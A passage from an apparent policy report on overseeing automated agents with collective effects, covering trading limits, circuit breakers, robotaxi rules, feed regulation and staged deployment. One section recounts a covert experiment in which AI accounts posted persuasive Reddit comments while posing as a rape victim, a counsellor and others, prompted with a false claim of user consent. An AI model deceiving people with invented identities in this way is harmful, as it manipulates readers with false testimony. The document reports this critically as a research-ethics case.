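| Trading firm that supplies liquidity | The firm's own profit | Slower traders with out-of-date offers | Offers are visible, but the strategy is secret | Trade less often |

Smoothing traffic is the easiest case to justify without individual consent. It inconveniences many people, but only slightly and briefly, and a driver who dislikes following an automated car can usually overtake it. A public announcement that such cars are in use would probably be enough.

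The bots in the colour game worked toward a goal the players already had, so nobody imposed a new goal on the players. If the bots worked as well when labelled as bots, there would be little reason to conceal what they were, but the follow-up experiment was too small to establish that.

Demoting hostile posts is more contentious because people disagree about the goal itself. Somebody has to decide what counts as hostile, and people whose posts are demoted may never learn that they have lost readers. Letting each user turn demotion on or off would address much of this objection, because a writer has a weaker complaint against a reader who chooses not to see a post than against a company that makes that choice for millions of readers.

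The trading firm doesn't claim to act for anyone else, so it doesn't need other people's permission to offer them better prices. Its conduct is legitimate if it follows fair rules that apply to the whole market. Others can also expect less of it, since a firm with no duty to keep buying may withdraw its offers in a crash, when other traders need them most.

### Secret AI accounts on r/changemyview

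On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a *delta* to comments that change their view. The forum, which had 3.8 million users, bans undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to test how persuasive the comments were.

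According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, a model acting as judge ranked them, and the top-ranked reply appeared on the forum after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from earlier posts. The instructions for that model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

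The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They reported that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience.

Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that 21 of the 34 AI accounts had their posts hidden within two weeks. The other 13 together made about 10 to 15 of the forum's 7,000 daily posts, or at most about 0.2%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one delta for every 13 comments. Deltas record changes in individual posters' views, so they do not show whether opinion in the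 forum as a whole shifted.

Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. A university ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee. The university told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but it considered the risks minimal and did not think they justified suppressing the results.

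After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish and apologised. The university promised stricter reviews. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that the university later denied responsibility, saying the lead researcher had left before the study started. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit said it was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

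### Whether a good purpose can replace consent

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment because people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. A hostile government would not ask for consent either. Their case has some merit, since arranged conversations are a poor guide to everyday influence. The posters had also invited counterarguments, and whether an argument is sound does not depend on whether a machine wrote it.

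Testimony is different because a claim to have survived abuse should persuade readers only if it is true, so the false identities gave them bad evidence. This was manipulative whether manipulation is defined as hidden influence or as interference with people's reasons.

Researchers can also study persuasion without deceiving an unsuspecting community. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from every participant but did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion among study participants over eight weeks of chatbot use. Neither design reproduces an argument between strangers in a public forum, so refusing to deceive people does limit what researchers can learn. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but stressed the importance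 of engaging with the communities involved.

In this case the community had already refused, because its rules banned undisclosed AI. The moderators also said they would have declined if asked. The researchers knew about the ban and broke it. Drivers behind a wave-damping car have not refused anything, and there is no practical way to ask them all.

The experiment also put the forum's members at risk without giving them a say, while the public would benefit from better knowledge of AI persuasion. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Losing that trust would harm even members who never saw the comments, so consent from everyone who received a reply would not have covered that harm. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest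 that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community.

Researchers need not reveal every detail when they consult people. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article borrowed the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing each instance. Researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept occasional undisclosed AI comments over the next year, without saying when the comments would appear. If the members said no, the researchers could start their own forum with different rules, although it might attract too few people to be useful.

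The secrecy also undermined the purpose that was supposed to justify it. The draft results described the AI comments as more persuasive than any known human benchmark, but The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that without a published paper, probably nobody will ever be able to assess that claim properly.

Like university researchers, companies experiment on the public. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered users' feeds to see whether more positive or negative content changed what they posted. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of researchers, condemned the Reddit experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) and said that companies were probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. If the public interest did not justify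 the Reddit experiment, commercial interest is an even weaker justification for experiments like these.

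## What oversight of agents with collective effects requires

Oversight can cover each agent's conduct, the number of agents, or their joint effect. A rule that robotaxis must stop at red lights covers conduct, and a cap of 500 robotaxis in a city covers numbers. A rule that robotaxis must not together delay the average bus by more than a minute would cover their joint effect. Agents that each behave well can still do harm together. When Waymo cars in San Francisco waited for help at dark traffic lights, each car's wait was a precaution, and the trouble came from how many waited at once.

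| Rules | What they cover | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Conduct: the orders that pass through one broker | The broker |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Conduct: one firm's programs, including how much a new one may trade | The trading firm |
| Price bands and trading halts | Joint effect: a sharp price move, whatever caused it | The exchange |
| US crash reports | Conduct: crashes involving an automated vehicle | The manufacturer or operator |
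| Robotaxi permits | Conduct, and sometimes numbers | The operator, and the authority that grants the permit |
| EU Digital Services Act | Joint effect: risks that a very large platform creates for society | The platform |
| AI disclosure laws | Conduct: whether people know they are dealing with an AI | The system's maker or user |

### Limits on one trading firm

US rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to set up, document and maintain controls on the risks of that access, including risks from customers who trade through the broker (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if, for example, it exceeds a credit limit or looks like a mistake. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adds that, with limited exceptions, the broker must have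 direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't switch them off.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's faulty program sent millions of unintended orders in 2012. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule, and ended in a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls. The case is evidence that firms may fail to build the controls, but it isn't evidence that the controls fail once built. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists firms that lack reasonable limits on orders, capital and credit. Nobody can count the malfunctions that such limits have prevented, so it is hard to judge how well the rule works.

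In the EU, a standard called RTS 6 sets detailed duties for firms that trade by algorithm. They must test a program before using it, and at first limit how many instruments it trades, the size and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of exchanges it uses. They must also have a *kill function*, which lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The initial limits are a form of staged deployment, but the rules are designed to contain a faulty program and do not require the firm to measure how other traders respond as the program's activity grows.

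This kind of control is weaker when a trader can override it, as a mistake in May 2022 showed. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it but only displayed warnings for the rest. The trader overrode the warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell sharply across Europe, most of all in the Nordic countries. A *hard block*, which the trader could not have overridden, would have stopped the whole order.

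Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a law firm's note, says that the crash led to an EU-wide supervisory review in 2024. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published the resulting non-binding guidance in February. It covers areas where national supervisors had diverged, including checks on orders, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, supervisors expect firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

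Limits on individual firms can't prevent correlated trading. If each firm can sell at most 1,000 contracts a minute, 20 firms that react to the same news can still sell 20,000 a minute between them.

### Price bands and 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges adopted rules that respond to the price itself. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes how these work for a single share. Software averages the trade prices of the past five minutes and sets a band around the average. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. When the best offer to sell drops to $38 and nobody bids that much, trading can continue for 15 seconds. If the situation hasn't changed by then, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

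Most of these episodes ended within the 15 seconds. After a full pause, prices tended to return to the range that applied before it, which suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news. But Moise and Flaherty found no fewer cancelled trades, their proxy for obvious errors, under the bands than under the simpler rule the bands replaced.

The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, with 1,058 of those pauses in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. Nearly half of the shares that such funds held had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so the funds were hard to value.

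The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three large funds that track the S&P 500 index. Two stayed close to the price of the index futures, and their spreads were about six times as wide as usual. The third had two trading pauses, and between them its spread reached more than 250 times the normal level. The funds held much the same shares, so the value of those shares can't explain the difference. The pauses may have driven market makers away, or trading in that fund may have already been bad and caused the pauses. The analysis was exploratory and does not settle which.

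Traders told the SEC that five-minute pauses were often too short for prices to settle, so trading in some funds paused again almost immediately. They also complained that the price bands were twice as wide at the opening as later in the morning, so prices could fall in bigger steps than they could recover. For example, a price that falls from $100 to $81 in two 10% steps needs five 5% steps to get back. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, blamed the day's volatility on the trading rules rather than the design of the funds, though it thought the halts had worked.

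### Halting the whole market

A market-wide halt, or *circuit breaker*, stops trading in all shares. In the United States it lasts 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close and another 15 if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The Flash Crash did not trigger a market-wide halt, because the threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%.

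The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group consisted of exchanges and the US brokerage regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were partly judging their own system.

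*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same four halts. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The two accounts are compatible if markets are volatile in the first minutes after a halt and calmer in the following hours.

Evidence from Europe covers many more halts. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examines halts in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments between April and December 2016. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, but spreads were wider. Volatility usually falls after an extreme moment even without a halt, so comparing volatility before and after probably overstates the halts' effect.

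The same researchers found that when a share's main exchange halted trading, activity also dropped drastically on other exchanges that were still open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. A halt can therefore reduce trading even on exchanges it doesn't cover.

### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market fell 5% and trading halted. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the market hit both limits again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

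Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, offer an explanation for selling before a market closure that doesn't depend on panic. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. If the market closes, an optimist can't sell shares to reduce the debt, however bad the news becomes. Optimists therefore sell before the closure, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers it and makes closure more likely. This is the *magnet effect*. At the moment of closure, the price depends entirely on what the pessimists think the shares are worth, even if they hold very little of the market's wealth. The extra volatility is greatest when they hold little, because the price then has further to fall.

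A later version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reports that market data support the model's predictions, and finds that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. Other studies disagree about whether the magnet effect occurs:

- *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* finds that on the Shanghai exchange, share prices moved faster as they approached their individual daily limits.
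- *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds that the pull of individual price ceilings grew up to sixfold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Only a small group of shares had reached their ceilings.
- Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, finds the opposite. Trading slowed down on the way to the trigger, whether high-frequency traders were very active or not.
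- WFE, the exchanges' trade body, reports that US traders held back just before the halts of March 2020.

The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect in March 2020, but its argument is weak. It points out that the index kept falling after each halt and stopped at levels unrelated to the 7% and 13% triggers. The magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before a trigger, so where they end up later is not a good test. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so investors had hardly any time to react to an approaching halt. The market approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

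The length of the halt could explain much of the disagreement. Investors in the model fear being unable to trade until the market closes for good, and a pause of a few minutes is much less threatening. In China, the second trigger, a 7% fall, ended trading for the day and was only two percentage points beyond the first. The United States had a similar arrangement in October 1997, when trading halted after the Dow fell 4.5%. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow fell to the level that closed the market for the day. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest avoiding rules that set the trigger for a short halt close to the trigger for a long one.

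Basing trading halts on volatility instead of a price level might also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues that this would weaken the magnet effect, but the result is theoretical, and traders might learn to anticipate a volatility trigger too.

### Stopping only the programs

South Korea has a trading halt, the *sidecar*, that applies only to automated agents. It suspends program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in futures prices. If programs are driving a fall, the sidecar should slow it.

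*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports 43 sidecars on the main KOSPI market by the end of July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Prices often kept falling until trading was fully halted. The halt on 29 July was the eighth (*Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, The Korea Times, 2026). In September, *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) described growing doubts about the system.

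On 15 October the exchange used sidecars to pause program trading on both of its markets, and then had to halt all trading on both. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers on KOSPI* (2026) attributes the fall to US inflation figures and doubts about spending on AI, with heavy selling by foreign investors. If that is right, pausing program trading could not have removed the cause.

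These cases are weak evidence against sidecars in general, because sidecars take effect on days when prices are already falling hard, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. The exchange could learn more by randomly varying the length of the pause. But the Korean record suggests that restricting automated agents is a poor remedy when people and programs want to sell for the same reason.

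### Rules for automated cars

In the United States, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The agency relaxed some of the reporting requirements in June 2025. The reports help it find dangerous faults, but they don't cover disruptions without a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or a car with cruise control starting a traffic jam half a kilometre behind it.

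California also requires permits and has used them to limit fleet sizes. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the robotaxi company Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, after another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which then dragged her. A cap limits how many cars can fail together, but regulators chose these figures in response to incidents, without estimating how many robotaxis the streets could handle.

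A California law that took effect in July 2026, AB 1777, comes closer to regulating a fleet as a whole. Emergency officials can mark out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Companies must also maintain a dedicated emergency telephone line. The law might have helped during the San Francisco power cut, when dispatchers spent hours on hold. It could also cause problems if dozens of cars left an area by the same street, and it is too new to know how well it works.

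The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems at first limited approval to small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. This limit was set out of caution about a new technology, not from a calculation about traffic. The UN's Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets minimum following distances and requires tests of how a single vehicle reacts to events such as another car cutting in. In January 2026 a UN working group approved a draft global regulation that relies more on manufacturers' safety management and on monitoring vehicles in use.

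In China, cities license robotaxi trials for particular areas and vehicles. In December 2025 the national government issued its first permits for conditionally automated private cars, covering two models on specified roads. Since February 2025 manufacturers have had to register software updates with the authorities. This matters for collective effects because one update can change every car of a model overnight.

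None of these regimes appears to include a test of string stability. The EU regulation requires automated vehicles to adapt to surrounding traffic, for instance by not disrupting its flow, but it sets no standard for how a line of cars must perform. A manufacturer can therefore sell a system that amplifies every slowdown, as all seven cruise control systems in the 2019 tests did, without breaking a rule.

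### Rules for feeds and AI accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act is the broadest attempt to regulate joint effects. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their systems create for elections, public debate, health and other matters. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider bots and other automated abuse. Platforms must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

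Each platform writes its own assessment, so the quality depends on what the platform chooses to measure. An ordinary experiment on half of its users can underestimate a feed's effect, because the feed also changes how the other half behave. A platform could therefore report a badly wrong estimate in good faith.

The act also entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling (the use of data about them). In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this choice easier to find and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed. The option protects people who want it, but the experiment on X's feed found no significant change in the views of people who switched the algorithm off. If that is typical, letting users opt out will do little to reverse existing effects.

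Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority have had the right under the act to request internal data to study these risks. Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. It fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers. In January 2026 it widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of the recommender system. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to enforce the act, but it doesn't show that feeds have become less harmful.

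Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

These laws protect people from one kind of deception, but they do not limit how many accounts one person can run. A thousand labelled accounts that repeat the same opinion could comply and still dominate a small forum. Labels may not weaken each account's influence much, since an AI label made no difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness in the British disclosure experiment. People who run covert swarms are also the least likely to obey these laws. A platform could restrict volume directly by limiting posts per verified person,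 though this would disadvantage anonymous users.

### Testing agents in groups

Tests on a single agent can miss small effects that add up. Engineers who test one car may not notice that it amplifies changes in speed by 2%, but behind 30 such cars the change is 81% larger. Testing a line of cars makes the fault much easier to see, though a short line can still miss slow disturbances that only grow further back. Regulators could require both a track test of a short line and a measurement of how one car responds to slow and quick changes in speed, which engineers can use to simulate a longer line.

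Other agents need to be tested in groups that include people. Route-choice agents that crowded onto one road when no people were playing did no harm in groups where people made up three quarters of the players. Testing them only with copies of themselves would have overstated the danger when agents are a small share of the group, and testing one agent among people would have missed the danger when they are a large share.

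Varied designs limit the damage from a shared fault. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each software system fails on one day in 1,000, stopping every car that uses it. With a single system, all 1,000 cars stop about once every three years. If four independent systems run 250 cars each, some cars stop about four times as often, but all 1,000 almost never stop on the same day. The average number of stopped cars is the same in both cases. This protection disappears if all four systems depend on the same mobile network or cloud service, so a regulator has to ask about suppliers as well as software.

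### Why a small pilot can mislead

In the second of the two-road networks, rerouting cars has no effect until a leader controls more than 25% of traffic. A city that runs a pilot with 10% will therefore measure no effect, even if it runs the pilot for longer or uses better instruments. Extrapolating from those results in a straight line would lead the city to conclude, wrongly, that rerouting has no effect at any share. A harmful system could look safe in a small pilot for the same reason.

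The city learns more from the pilot if it also measures what is cancelling the effect. In that network, free drivers cancel it by leaving the second road as controlled cars arrive.

| Share controlled | Average travel time | Free drivers still on the second road |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.750 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.750 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.750 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.750 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0% |

The last column falls steadily, so after the 10% pilot an analyst could use it to predict that the free drivers will run out at 25%. The analyst could not predict this from the travel time.

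The warning sign can be different for conventions. In the naming model where people remember three encounters, committed agents must make up one ninth of the population to overturn the established name. Suppose people reconsider after every three encounters, and a few extra people briefly try the new name. The last column shows how much of that disturbance remains after each round of reconsidering.

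| Committed share | Other people using the new name | Disturbance left after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 7% | 75% |
| 11.1% | 16% | 100% |

Just below the threshold, the group still mostly uses the old name, but it recovers much more slowly from small disturbances. A slow recovery would be a reason to stop adding agents. Real groups are noisier than this model, so the slowdown may be hard to detect, and some systems may reach a threshold without slowing down first.

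Raising the share in stages is therefore safer than going from a small pilot to full use, provided that each stage lasts long enough for people to respond. The stages should begin in separate places, so that one city can be compared with another. They should be smaller where the change is hard to undo. Drivers can return to their old routes, for example, but a group that has adopted a new convention may keep it after the agents leave. Somebody also has to count every company's agents together, because if three companies each complete a harmless pilot with 10% of a city's traffic and keep their agents running, the combined share is 30%, which none of them has tested.

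### Stopping agents without causing a shock

A regulator that allows agents in stages also needs a way to remove them. Switching them all off at once could do harm if people have come to depend on what they do. In the three days before the Flash Crash, high-frequency accounts supplied about a third of the best offers to sell E-mini contracts. If these firms' kill functions cancelled all those offers at once, other traders' orders would move the price further. If the firms cancelled because the market was already under stress, they would add to that stress.

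Halting the whole market avoids part of this problem because it stops buyers and sellers together, but it still needs coordination. In March 2020 the futures exchange CME halted trading by hand about a minute after the stock exchanges' automatic signal, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The MWCB Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one rehearsal a year. Cities could hold similar drills with robotaxi companies.

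For other agents, a gradual withdrawal is usually better. A trading firm could stop taking new positions and reduce its offers over several minutes, unless its program is malfunctioning so badly that each second adds to the damage. A robotaxi that loses its connection could drive to the nearest safe place to pull over, instead of stopping in its lane as the cars in Wuhan did. Wave-damping cars could return to ordinary driving a few at a time, since waves came back on the circular track when the controlled car stopped damping them. A company should test the shutdown at each stage of deployment, because a procedure that is harmless for ten cars may block a city when a thousand cars follow it.

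### Cost, secrecy and uncertain blame

Testing agents in groups costs more than testing them one at a time, and large firms can afford it more easily than small ones. Heavy requirements could therefore reduce the variety of designs that oversight is supposed to encourage. Regulators could limit this risk by scaling the requirements to an agent's total activity, so that a company with 20 cars would not need the same tests as one with 20,000. The cost also varies greatly between fields. Seven cars and a straight road were enough to reveal the instability of a popular cruise control system, whereas a realistic test of trading programs would need the programs of competing firms.

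Those firms have good reasons to keep their programs secret, since rivals could exploit a known strategy. A platform that publishes its exact ranking rules also helps spammers. But an outsider who wants to measure joint effects seldom needs the code. Researchers measured trading races in London using the exchange's messages, and the cameras on Interstate 24 recorded ordinary traffic. Outsiders most need a record of how many agents were active, where and when, and of the outcome for everyone else. Companies could give this to a regulator or approved researchers without publishing it. Records of when a company switched a system on or off, ideally at random, would be especially valuable because they would help separate the agents' effect from everything else that changed.

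Whether to keep the safeguards themselves secret is harder to judge. Guillaumie and colleagues note that traders may rush to sell before a trading halt if they know its exact trigger, but may be unwilling to offer liquidity if they don't know how long the halt will last. The researchers found no clear evidence on whether disclosure helps or harms stability.

Blame is often uncertain even with good data. Suppose two companies each control 15% of the traffic in a network where harm begins at 25%. Either company could end the harm by withdrawing its cars, so by one reasonable test each is responsible for all of it. Each can also truthfully say that its cars would do no harm if the other company left. Waiting to prove which company is at fault would let the harm continue.

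Some rules avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on blame. An exchange halts trading when prices fall far enough, without first establishing the cause, which people may still dispute years later, as they do with the Flash Crash. A city could reduce every fleet by the same proportion when bus delays pass a set level. This would sometimes restrict a company that had done nothing wrong, which is easier to justify with a short, automatic restriction than with a fine. Fines and bans should require evidence about a particular company's conduct.
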